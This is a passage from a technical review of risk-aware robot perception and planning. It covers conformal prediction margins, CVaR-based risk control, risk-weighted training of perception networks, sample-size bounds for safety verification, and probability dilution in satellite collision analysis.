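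The margin can also be a scaling factor. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) fit an ellipse to the sensor points from each obstacle. The score is the factor by which the ellipse equation must be relaxed to cover the true points. A chosen score of 1.44 lengthens every axis by a factor of 1.2, the square root of the score. An ellipse that reaches 1 m from its centre gains 20 cm, and one that reaches 10 cm gains 2 cm, so this score suits errors that grow with the size of the obstacle.

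In that method each calibration example is one obstacle, so the guarantee applies to one obstacle at a time. With ten obstacles and 95% coverage for each, the chance of covering all ten is about 60% if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Scoring a whole scene by its worst box, as in the four steps above, avoids this problem.

### Average coverage

The 95% is an average over all the scenes the robot might meet. Suppose the boxes cover the obstacles 99% of the time in daylight, which makes up 90% of scenes, and 59% of the time at night, which makes up the other 10%. The average is 95%, but a robot that works only at night gets 59%. Conformal prediction guarantees only the average, which Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, contrasts with the stronger requirement of 95% coverage for each observation.

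The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 scenes, there is a 13.5% chance that the set is too easy and the resulting margin has true coverage below 90%. A designer who wants to be 99% sure that one particular set gives at least 95% coverage needs 90 scenes.

### How acting on the bounds can break them

A robot's planner uses the enlarged boxes to choose a route, and the route determines what the robot sees next. Suppose the designer records the calibration scenes while the robot drives with the original boxes. With the enlarged boxes, the robot takes a wider path around the same chairs and bollards and sees them from new distances and angles, where the detector may make larger errors. These views are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. Recording again with the new margin leads to the same problem, because it produces another margin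 and another set of routes.

People make the problem worse because they respond to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). A car that keeps far away from a pedestrian barely affects how the pedestrian walks, so the recorded prediction errors are small. Those small errors lead to a small margin. The car then passes close by, and the pedestrian steps aside in a way that the recorded data doesn't contain.

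### Calibrating on whole environments

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) removes the dependence on the route for obstacles that don't move. It treats each room as one calibration example, and the room's score is the largest margin the detector needs at any of 2,000 sampled positions. If the margin is large enough for a new room, it is large enough at all the sampled positions there, whichever ones the planner visits.

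The worst-viewpoint method needs a much larger margin than a version that averages over viewpoints. For 85% coverage, it added 0.73 m, while the averaging version added 0.02 m. The robot recovers some of the space as it moves. In a room where the guarantee holds, every enlarged box contains the obstacle, so the obstacle must lie where all the boxes overlap. The robot therefore treats only the overlap as occupied, which shrinks with each new view.

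The detector was calibrated on 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Another test changed how strongly the planner favoured getting close to the goal. With the averaged margin, the share of runs in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space rose from 54% to 64%, although collisions fell from 14% to 2%. With the worst-viewpoint margin, that share rose only from 0% to 2%, and the robot still had no collisions.

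Dixit and colleagues then ran a four-legged robot through 30 real layouts of four to eight chairs. The robot stayed safe in 90% of them with the worst-viewpoint margin, but hit a chair in half of them with the averaged margin. Thirty trials are enough to show that the two methods differ but not to confirm the 85% guarantee, since 27 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

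A scene used to tune the detector can't also be used to measure its errors, so using more scenes for tuning leaves fewer for calibration. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of their 400 rooms for tuning, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of runs. When they used 300, calibrating on the remaining 100 required a margin of 0.93 m, and the robot reached the goal in only 76% of runs.

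*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to labels. A wheeled robot builds a map that gives each cell a probability for each label. It has to stay 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. An environment's score is one minus the lowest probability the map gave to a true label in any observed cell at any moment on ten sample routes. The chosen score sets a threshold, and each cell keeps every label whose probability reaches that threshold. The planner then uses the largest distance required for any of the cell's remaining labels. If this leaves no route, the robot explores until the sets of labels shrink.

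They calibrated on 50 simulated environments and tested on 61 new ones. One comparison planner built its sets directly from the map's probabilities, as if these were correct. Another used only the most likely label. The coverage column gives the share of environments in which every observed cell's set always contained the true label.

| Planner | Target | Coverage | Missions completed | Average path |
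|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from map probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from map probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Sets from map probabilities | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

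Most failures of the comparison planners occurred when the map labelled a person partly hidden by trees as a tree. The robot then planned to keep half a metre away instead of four metres. The conformal set for such a cell contained "person" as well as "tree".

The mission rates are higher than the coverage rates because a wrong label far from the route does no harm. The large gap in coverage therefore overstates the practical gain at the strictest setting, where conformal sets failed in one mission and uncalibrated sets failed in about four. The gain in completed missions is clear at the 90% target.

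Sundarsingh and colleagues also moved the trees to random places, varied their number and changed the light to dawn or dusk. Without new calibration data, coverage at the 90% target fell to 80.3%, and the share of missions completed fell to 93.4%. They found that changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light.

A demonstration on a real robot included a 99% coverage setting with the same 50 calibration environments, but guaranteeing 99% coverage requires at least 99 environments unless every cell keeps every label. The guarantee also does not cover objects that return no sensor reading, because the map treats their cells as free space.

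### Adjusting the bounds while driving

A robot that predicts people's movements can soon compare each forecast with where the person went and adjust its error bound. For a 10% miss rate, a simple rule is to raise the bound by 9 cm whenever the error exceeds it and lower it by 1 cm otherwise. The bound stops drifting when one error in ten exceeds it, whatever the distribution of errors. This rule doesn't need exchangeable data, but it only controls the long-run frequency of misses.

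In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this form for a robot in crowds, with a separate bound for each step of the forecast. They add a second term that grows with the accumulated excess of misses and makes the bound infinite if the excess gets too large. With this term, they prove that the miss rate one step ahead is at most the target plus an allowance. The allowance shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the theorem guarantees little for a short trip.

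A limit on how often forecasts miss also doesn't prevent the misses from occurring in a row. If a robot checks its forecasts ten times a second for 40 seconds and 10% of them miss, all 40 misses could occur during a single four-second encounter, which is long enough for a collision.

Large bounds can freeze a planner that treats them as hard limits. *CoCoNav* therefore uses them as penalties while it plans, then checks whether the planned movement respects them. If it doesn't, the robot tries slower, turning and braking movements. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. Steps where this happens, or where the robot loses track of a pedestrian, count against the guarantee.

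Guo and colleagues simulated 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians walking towards the robot, across its path or in all directions, and ran ten trials for each of the nine combinations. *CoCoNav* reached the goal in 83 of the 90 trials and collided in two. MPPI, a standard planner that averages many sampled movements, reached the goal in 47 and collided in 26.

An older adaptive method had the opposite weakness. It adjusts the target miss rate instead of the bound, so after a run of misses its target coverage can reach 100%, which requires an infinite bound. With eight oncoming pedestrians, the method averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for *CoCoNav*, and never reached the goal within the time limit.

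The advantage was more in progress than in safety. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians walking in all directions, Guo and colleagues changed only the calibration rule. The success rate rose from 20% with the older rule to 100% with theirs, but the collision rate also rose, from 10% to 20%, so a run could count as a success despite a collision. The team also put the system on a four-legged robot but reported no success or collision rates for it. They acknowledge that the bounds cover errors in forecasts but not errors in detecting people or locating the robot.

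### Changing the plan in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with people's reactions by limiting how much the plan can change between rounds of data collection. The car starts with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough for any permitted way of driving. It drives with this plan many times, and the recorded errors show what radius the plan really needed. A smaller radius would change the car's plan, and the new plan would change the pedestrian's behaviour. The next radius therefore includes an allowance:

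next radius = measured radius + κ × change in radius

Here κ is an upper limit on how much the prediction error can increase, through the new plan, for each metre the radius changes. If the current radius is 2 m, the measured one is 1 m and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 m, which is the measured 1 m plus half of the 0.67 m change. A planner that ignored the reaction would set the radius to 1 m.

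In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target coverage was 90% and each round had 1,000 runs. The radius settled near 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated after each round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only later. Coverage also fell to nearly zero when they calibrated once and kept a radius of 0.54 m. Coverage here measures how often the pedestrian stayed within the radius, not how often the car avoided a collision.

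In a second simulation with six quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, including those with no valid guarantee. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the test gives little evidence about how much the allowance improves safety. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m while coverage stayed above 90%. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third, but in this simulation the radius settled with κ at 0.6.

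The main difficulty is knowing κ, which measures how strongly people react to the car, or estimating it from data. The guarantee fails if the true reaction is stronger than the value used. The method also needs a first radius that is already safe and many repetitions of the same situation, which are easier to arrange on a test track than on a public street.

### Coverage as a form of value at risk

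The margin of 0.31 m in the first example is a cautious estimate of the VaR of the detector's error at a tail fraction of 0.05. Like VaR, it does not depend on how large the errors above it are. If the largest error in the 99 scenes were 24 m instead of 2.40 m, the margin would still be 0.31 m.

Simeone makes the connection exact. Suppose a set of states contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and the robot picks the action whose worst cost within the set is lowest. The VaR of that action is then no higher than this worst cost, because the cost can exceed it only when the true state lies outside the set. For the dark patch, with probabilities of 0.91 for a shadow, 0.07 for debris and 0.02 for a drop, the rule gives these choices:

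| α | States in the set | Worst cost of driving on | Worst cost of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | shadow | 0 | 5 | drive on |
| 0.05 | shadow, debris | 10 | 5 | detour |
| 0.01 | shadow, debris, drop | 200 | 5 | detour |

The worst costs of continuing to drive equal the VaRs calculated earlier. Simeone also proves that a robot that minimises VaR loses nothing by using a set instead of the full belief, provided the set is the right one. A robot that minimises expected cost needs the full belief.

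In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to average coverage, the kind that conformal prediction provides. They prove that planning for the worst case within the set is the best rule for a decision-maker who knows only the set and its average coverage. They also show that the best sets for this purpose are not always those that keep the most probable states, and give a method for building better ones. Their experiments covered medical diagnosis and recommendations, not robots.

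For a robot, these better sets can be more dangerous. Suppose the probabilities are 0.84 for a shadow, 0.09 for a drop and 0.07 for debris, and the only alternative to driving on is to call an operator at a cost of 40. At α = 0.1, a set of the most probable states contains the shadow and the drop, so the robot calls the operator. But the shadow and the debris have a total probability of 0.91, which is also enough, and the worst cost of driving on within that set is only 10. A robot that uses the set with the lowest VaR therefore drives on, with a 9% chance of falling down the drop.

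*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that a conformal set, unlike a list of probabilities, doesn't give a numerical assessment of risk. A planner can't calculate an action's CVaR from the set alone, because CVaR also depends on how bad the cases outside the set are and how likely each one is.

### Controlling CVaR directly

Conformal risk control replaces the count of misses with a loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the margin grows. For a detector, the loss could be how far an obstacle sticks out of its enlarged box. The designer picks the smallest margin for which

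(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra B counts the new scene as if it had the worst possible loss. If the scenes are exchangeable, the average loss on a new scene is then within the limit. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this gives the ordinary conformal margin. With 99 scenes and a limit of 0.05, it allows four misses, so the margin is again 0.31 m.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends this from average losses to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. This is probably possible because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR through an ordinary average. The formula also divides by the tail fraction α, which loosens the bound by multiplying the weight of the imaginary worst scene by 1/α. If an obstacle can stick out by up to 3 m and α is 0.05, this scene alone adds 3 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.6 m to the bound with 99 calibration scenes, so the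 designer could not guarantee a CVaR below 0.6 m even if no obstacle stuck out in any of them. With 999 scenes, the figure is 0.06 m.

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) applies the idea to a vehicle's planner. Its method covers the measures that satisfy all six axioms, including CVaR. It weights each calibration error by its rank. For CVaR, the errors in the tail get equal weight and all others get none. The planner bases its safety distance on the weighted average of the errors.

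For the 99 detector scores, the CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 is about 0.80 m, compared with a coverage margin of 0.31 m. The allowance for the new scene raises the CVaR further. A single mislabelled calibration scene can make a CVaR margin useless. If it raised the largest error to 24 m, for example, the CVaR would be 5.2 m.

Eom and Ersal report that their method was safer and planned faster than an existing CVaR planner in simulated obstacle avoidance when the assumed error distribution was wrong. Computing the weights requires the true distribution of losses, which the method estimates from a second held-out dataset. Simulations suggest that the guarantee still holds with this estimate, but the proof does not show it.

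Both methods still need exchangeable data, so they don't solve the problem of a robot whose actions change what it sees. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Like *CoCoNav*, it adjusts the bound online, but it steers the CVaR of the losses observed so far, rather than the frequency of misses, towards a target. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the data, and the gap to the target shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The experiments cover investment portfolios and toxic output from language models. On a robot, the method would estimate the size of the tail losses only from large errors that had already happened.

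## Training and testing perception by the harm its errors cause

A conformal margin depends on how often perception errs and by how much, but not on the harm the errors cause. The usual detector scores don't account for harm either. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

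They score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

Here v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, d is the distance and t is the reaction time, set to 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s, an object 50 m ahead requires gentle braking of 1.1 m/s², while one 10 m ahead requires an emergency stop at 7.1 m/s². For a phantom object, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for as long as the phantom lasts. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s.

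Kaul and colleagues scored three detectors on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The scores also changed how the detectors compared. On one dataset, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but CenterPoint's would have caused a third less unnecessary braking. BEVFusion reported only 3,440 phantom cars but missed more real ones than the other two.

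These scores come from recorded drives, so the car never reacts to an error. The check for possible collisions also ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars counted as critical on that dataset were outside the car's path. A stricter check reduced the number of critical missed cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases to investigate, not to certify safety.

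### Perception errors as actions

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, had already used the harm from errors to train perception. For a given controller, they calculate the consequences of each possible perception error, using a Markov decision process in which the "action" is the error. In state s, perception makes an error e, the controller acts as if the state were s + e, and the system moves to a new state. An error model gives the probability of each error in each state.

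The risk of an error is the CVaR of all future costs if perception makes that error now and its later errors follow the error model. Corso and colleagues calculate it by dynamic programming, keeping a distribution of costs for each state and error. The method doesn't search for a best action, so it avoids the flaw described earlier. They prefer CVaR to the average because the error model is only a guess about a network they haven't trained yet.

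Suppose the delivery robot approaches a real drop and takes one picture per metre, the last at 1 m from the drop. Each picture has a 30% chance of missing the drop, independently of the others, and the robot stops if it detects the drop in any of them. A fall has a harm of 200 and a stop has a harm of 0. The table shows the risk of a miss at each distance, with a tail fraction of 0.1.

| Distance | Average cost after a miss | CVaR after a miss | Cost after a detection |
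|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.6 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 m | 18 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 m | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Too close to stop | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A missed detection at 5 m does little harm because four more images follow. A miss at 3 m does much less harm on average than a miss at the last moment, but its CVaR is almost as high.

Corso and colleagues use this risk in two ways. The first is to add it to the loss, the number that training minimises:

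total loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk of the error

The weight λ sets how much the added risk term counts in the training loss. In one test, a motor keeps a pendulum upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way, but if it estimates 0, the motor does nothing. A squared-error loss penalizes both errors equally, while the risk term penalizes the second more.

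The second use is to choose training data. Each state gets a weight, which is the risk of the worst error there minus the risk of making no error, and states with higher weights supply more training images. In the table, the weight is 200 at 1 m. It is zero when the robot is too close to stop, because even perfect perception would not prevent the fall.

### Results for a pendulum and an aircraft

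In the pendulum tests, Corso and colleagues counted how many steps passed before the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees, up to 500. They trained each network five times. With 10,000 noisy training examples, the new loss raised the average from 234 steps to 492. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 steps to 500.

These figures are the best from five levels of caution, and the best level differed between the two tests. Across all five, the new loss gave between 391 and 492 steps, and the risk-chosen data gave between 273 and 500. The smallest gain, from 152 steps to 273, could be chance, because the standard errors were 89 and 65. Too much caution reduced performance, probably because accurate perception would help in few states when the calculation is always based on the worst future.

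In the larger test, a network processed images from a camera on a simulated aircraft to detect other aircraft, and a controller made the aircraft climb or descend if the network detected one. The error model included only missed aircraft. Corso and colleagues built it by running the original network on 10,000 simulated images and recording where it missed an aircraft. The states with the highest weights were those with just enough time left to avoid a collision.

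They then simulated 1,000 nearly head-on encounters in which the two aircraft would have come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally if neither had changed course. Choosing data by risk reduced these near-collisions by 33%, and combining this with the new loss reduced them by 37%. The new loss alone helped only slightly. Each method had three networks, so the difference between 33% and 37% may be due to chance.

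The improvement in safety barely showed in standard scores. The original network detected 38% of aircraft in a general set of test images, and the network trained with both methods detected 39%. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, rose from 78% to 79%, so the new network's greater safety did not come just from raising more alarms.

Some of the gain may have come from more relevant training images rather than from the risk weights. The risk-chosen images came from the same range of speeds and headings as the test encounters, while the original training images showed aircraft in random positions and orientations. The comparison did not include a network trained on similar encounters without risk weights, so the two effects can't be separated. The test also assumed that once the aircraft detected the other one, it knew the other's exact position. Corso and colleagues state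 that their method gives no safety guarantee.

Their error model also assumes that each error depends only on the current state. In the pavement example, a detector that misses the drop at 5 m may miss it in every later picture for the same reason. If so, the first miss causes a harm of 200 instead of an average of 1.6, and training would give far too little weight to distant views.

### A side effect on calibration

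A loss that favours safe errors can make a network's probabilities less accurate. Suppose a network learns to output the probability p of a drop, and drops appear in 2% of images of some kind. Ordinary training would lead it to output 0.02 for those images. If the loss adds a penalty of 20 × (1 − p) for every image that contains a drop, the output that minimises the loss rises to about 0.033.

That may be useful if a simple controller acts on the output. But if a planner uses it to calculate CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1, the CVaR of driving over the dark patch rises from 47 to just over 70, so the robot applies caution twice. Designers can avoid this by recalibrating the network on representative data after training, although this may undo part of the new loss's effect. Choosing training data by risk can cause a similar problem if it makes drops more common in training than on the street.

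The risk is also specific to one controller. If the robot gets better brakes, a miss at 1 m may become harmless, and the designer has to recalculate the weights. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) mentions another approach, which turns system-wide safety requirements into accuracy requirements for perception.

### How many test runs are enough

Testing the complete robot doesn't require a separate score for each perception error. The tester runs the robot in randomly chosen situations and records the cost of each run. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, proved that the highest cost in N independent runs is at least the VaR at tail fraction α with probability

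1 − (1 − α)^N

With 59 runs and α = 0.05, the confidence level is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that at most 5% of future runs will have a higher cost than the worst of the 59. This holds because, if more than 5% of runs exceeded some cost, the chance that all 59 stayed at or below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%.

The formula works for any robot and any distribution of costs. It also gives the earlier figure of 90 scenes for 99% confidence in one calibration set. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, 59 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 5%.

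Such a rate would be unacceptable on a public street, and stricter limits need many more runs:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

At one minute per run, 3 million runs would take nearly six years. In their 2024 survey, Akella and colleagues list the last three rates as typical industrial requirements and call the number of samples the most notable open problem in this kind of testing.

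The guarantee applies to a controller chosen before the test. Suppose a designer tests ten controllers that each fail slightly more than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through 59 runs without a failure is about 39%. To keep 95% confidence, the designer needs to run each controller 104 times. The runs must also come from the conditions the robot will work in, so 59 trips down one street give little evidence about the rest of the city.

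### From value at risk to CVaR

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, extended the method to CVaR and EVaR, but the tester must then also know the highest possible cost. For CVaR, their bound simplifies to

(1 − ε/α) × worst observed cost + (ε/α) × highest possible cost

Here ε is the share of runs that might have a higher cost than the worst one observed, and it must be smaller than α. With ε = 0.02, 95% confidence requires 149 runs. With the same ε and α = 0.1, the bound is 80% of the worst observed cost plus 20% of the highest possible cost.

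For driving over the dark patch, a set of 149 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one fall. If it does, the worst observed cost and the bound are both 200, although the true CVaR is 47. More runs don't lower the bound, because it uses only the worst one. The limits in the section on sampling error, which use every sample, decrease as the number of runs grows. The newer bound is more useful when every run has gone well.

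Akella and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without getting too close to one another. They repeated the set of 149 runs 50 times. Each time, the bounds for CVaR and EVaR were at least as high as the true values, as estimated from a separate set of 20,000 runs.

An example in the 2024 survey shows why the tail matters. Two neural networks, one trained by imitation and the other using a barrier function, each steered a simulated car through a left turn 1,000 times. The barrier-function network kept a larger average margin from the lane limit, but it crossed the limit in 13.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the imitation network, and had a higher CVaR. The failure rates alone show which controller was safer, but CVaR also measures how far the car strayed in its worst runs.

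### Tests on real robots

Simulated tests are easy to run, but a simulated robot may move differently from a real one. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured this difference. They gave real robots random commands, compared each movement with a simple model's prediction, and took the largest error as the size of the gap. They then tested their controllers in simulation with random disturbances up to that size.

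For small wheeled robots in a Georgia Tech laboratory, 600 measurements gave a gap that covers at least 99.5% of single movements, with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave a gap that covers at least 97%. Each controller then performed well in 300 simulated runs, which supports a success rate of at least 99%. Akella and colleagues had tried at least ten controller designs for each robot, which weakens the 99% figure, but 20,000 further simulated runs confirmed the bounds.

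All 40 runs with the real wheeled robots and all 10 with the real four-legged robot succeeded. By the same formula, these runs alone show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively. The stronger figure of 99% depends on the simulation. The measured gap applies to one movement at a time. If errors are independent and each movement has a 99.5% chance of staying within the gap, the chance that 200 movements in a row all stay within it is 37%.

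The experiment did not test perception, because the controllers received the robots' true positions. To cover perception errors, the tester would need to measure a second gap, between what the robot's sensors report and what is really there.

### Injecting perception errors

Newer tests alter the perception system's output and let the vehicle react. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way passed through. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct perception and 9,661 in which they injected one of six types of error.

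Five types of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed cars, blind regions, rotated positions, phantom cars and delays. The sixth type, which multiplied every car's distance from the junction by a random factor between 0 and 2, reduced the smallest distance between cars but did not significantly increase collisions. A large position error can therefore do less harm than a small one. The sixth type could misplace a car 100 m from the junction by up to 100 m, while the longest delay, 0.58 seconds, would misplace a car at the top speed of 54 km/h by only about 9 m.

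The result for phantom cars matters for risk-weighted training because Corso and colleagues left false alarms out of their risk calculation, assuming that false alarms affect only efficiency. That may be true for an aircraft in otherwise empty sky, but a car at a busy junction can hit another vehicle when it reacts to a phantom car.

How long an error lasts also matters. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the vehicle ahead from perception for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, the gap shrank to less than 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception. Counting missed frames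 would not show that the controller needs to keep track of vehicles that briefly disappear.

### Errors that the simulator never produces

Risk-weighted training covers only the errors in its error model, and sampling-based testing covers only what happens in its runs. Nascimento and colleagues note that some error models start from the real objects in a scene and then hide or move them. Such models cannot produce phantom objects, so the computed risk from phantom objects is zero regardless of the number of runs.

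Suppose a simulator reproduces 90% of the situations a robot will meet. If 59 simulated runs show a failure rate of at most 5%, the real rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, because the robot might fail in every situation the simulator misses. With 3 million runs the first term falls almost to zero, but the real rate could still be about 10%.

Simulators can also produce accidents that would not happen on a real road. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving systems in the same scenes, both with traffic that repeated its recorded movements and with traffic that reacted to the test car. With reactive traffic, the rate of collisions that were not the test car's fault was 0.28 lower, and the rate of collisions that were its fault was 0.04 higher, though that increase could be chance. The replayed traffic produced 200 collisions with other vehicles in which the test car was not at fault.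 Of these, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the test car had rarely braked hard beforehand. A car trained on a risk measure that counts these collisions as harm could learn to avoid slowing down.

Error models based on real sensor data can close part of the gap. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses recorded sensor readings to estimate how perception behaves in each environmental condition, then combines these estimates with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also checks whether the resulting guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

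For the delivery robot, such a check could compare the assumed 30% miss rate per picture with the rate in a new city. With five independent pictures, a 30% miss rate means the robot fails to notice 0.24% of drops. If the rate in the new city is 50%, it fails to notice 3.1%, about 13 times as many.

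## Why noisier sensing can lower the computed risk

A robot in a new city may also sense its surroundings less accurately than before, because of rain, distance or a cheaper sensor. Beyond a certain level of noise, worse sensing unexpectedly lowers the computed risk, even when the obstacle is straight ahead. Engineers who track satellites first encountered this problem and call it probability dilution.

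### Satellites on a collision course

When two satellites are due to pass close together, their operators compute the probability of a collision. The encounter is so brief that they can do the calculation in a plane at right angles to the satellites' relative motion. One satellite is at the centre of a disc whose radius R is the combined radius of the two. The other has a normal distribution of possible positions, with a standard deviation S in each direction. The collision probability is the share of that distribution inside the disc.

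If the two measured positions coincide, the probability is

p = 1 − exp(−R² / (2S²))

When S is much smaller than R, p is close to 1. As S grows, the distribution spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size, so p falls towards zero. Any other pair of measured positions gives a lower probability at the same S.

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) shows that if S is ten times R, p can't exceed 0.5%. An operator would then always calculate at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide head-on.

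Operators act even when the collision probability is low. With NASA's high-risk threshold of about 4.4 in 10,000, they would detect 91.2% of real head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 64.8% when it is 20 times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R. For data this noisy, the detection rate is roughly 1 − (threshold / highest possible p). Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 raises the detection rate to 92% when S is 20 times R, but operators would still detect none when S is more than about 71 times R.

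If the measured positions differ, the computed collision probability first rises with noise and then falls. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) describes the same curve in reverse, as new tracking data reduce the uncertainty in the week before an encounter. The probability starts low, climbs to a peak and then usually drops sharply. In one archived case, the probability was 7 in 10 million but would have reached 4.6 in 10,000 if the uncertainty had shrunk around the same measured positions.

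### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues see dilution as one case of a wider problem. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must sum to one, so a noisy measurement that lowers the first raises the second, even though nobody has found evidence of safety.

Their theorem concerns any belief about an unknown quantity that takes the form of a probability density with no infinitely high peak. Choose any confidence level below 100% and any frequency below 100%. There is then a false statement about the quantity that receives at least that confidence, at least that often, over repeated measurements. The proof takes three steps:

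1. Draw a small region around the true value. Because the density has a finite height, the probability inside the region shrinks to zero as the region shrinks.
2. Make the region small enough that its probability stays below, say, 5% for 99% of possible measurements.
3. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but it receives at least 95% confidence in 99% of cases.

Suppose a robot estimates a bollard's sideways position with a standard deviation of 25 cm. Whatever it measures, it will assign a probability of at least 96.8% to the false statement that the bollard is more than 1 cm from its true position. This is harmless because no planner acts on such a statement. A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the theorem's proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and noting that the bullet had seemed almost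 certain to land outside it.

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, accepts that it is in a sense "obvious" that statements afflicted with false confidence exist. The harder question is which useful statements are affected. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found the most extreme cases in non-linear combinations of several unknowns, such as products and ratios. The distance between two objects is also a non-linear combination, since it involves squaring and adding their separations in each direction.

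Martin proved a partial result for normally distributed errors. Suppose the true position is exactly on the edge of a region. If the edge is straight, the probability that the belief assigns to the far side is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated measurements, so it exceeds 0.95 only 5% of the time. If the region is a disc, the area outside it includes everything beyond the tangent line at that point and more, so the probability of being outside is always higher than it would be for a straight edge. When the noise's standard deviation equals the disc's radius, this probability never falls below 0.6.

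The theorem doesn't cover beliefs over a short list of states, such as shadow, debris and drop, because these have no density.

### Is the low probability wrong?

Many Bayesians see no paradox. Space is vast and satellites are small, so two satellites whose positions are almost unknown probably won't collide. Hejduk and colleagues compare them to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are unlikely to be side by side only because most pairs of cars there aren't.

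This reply is correct about how often collisions happen, but it doesn't show whether the computed probability is useful for deciding when to brake. Suppose people stand at random in a huge square, and a robot's sensor has an error of 5 m. Of the encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5%, about 0.5% will end in a collision if nobody reacts, so the probability is calibrated. But if the robot brakes only when the probability exceeds 5%, it will never brake, and it will hit every person in its path.

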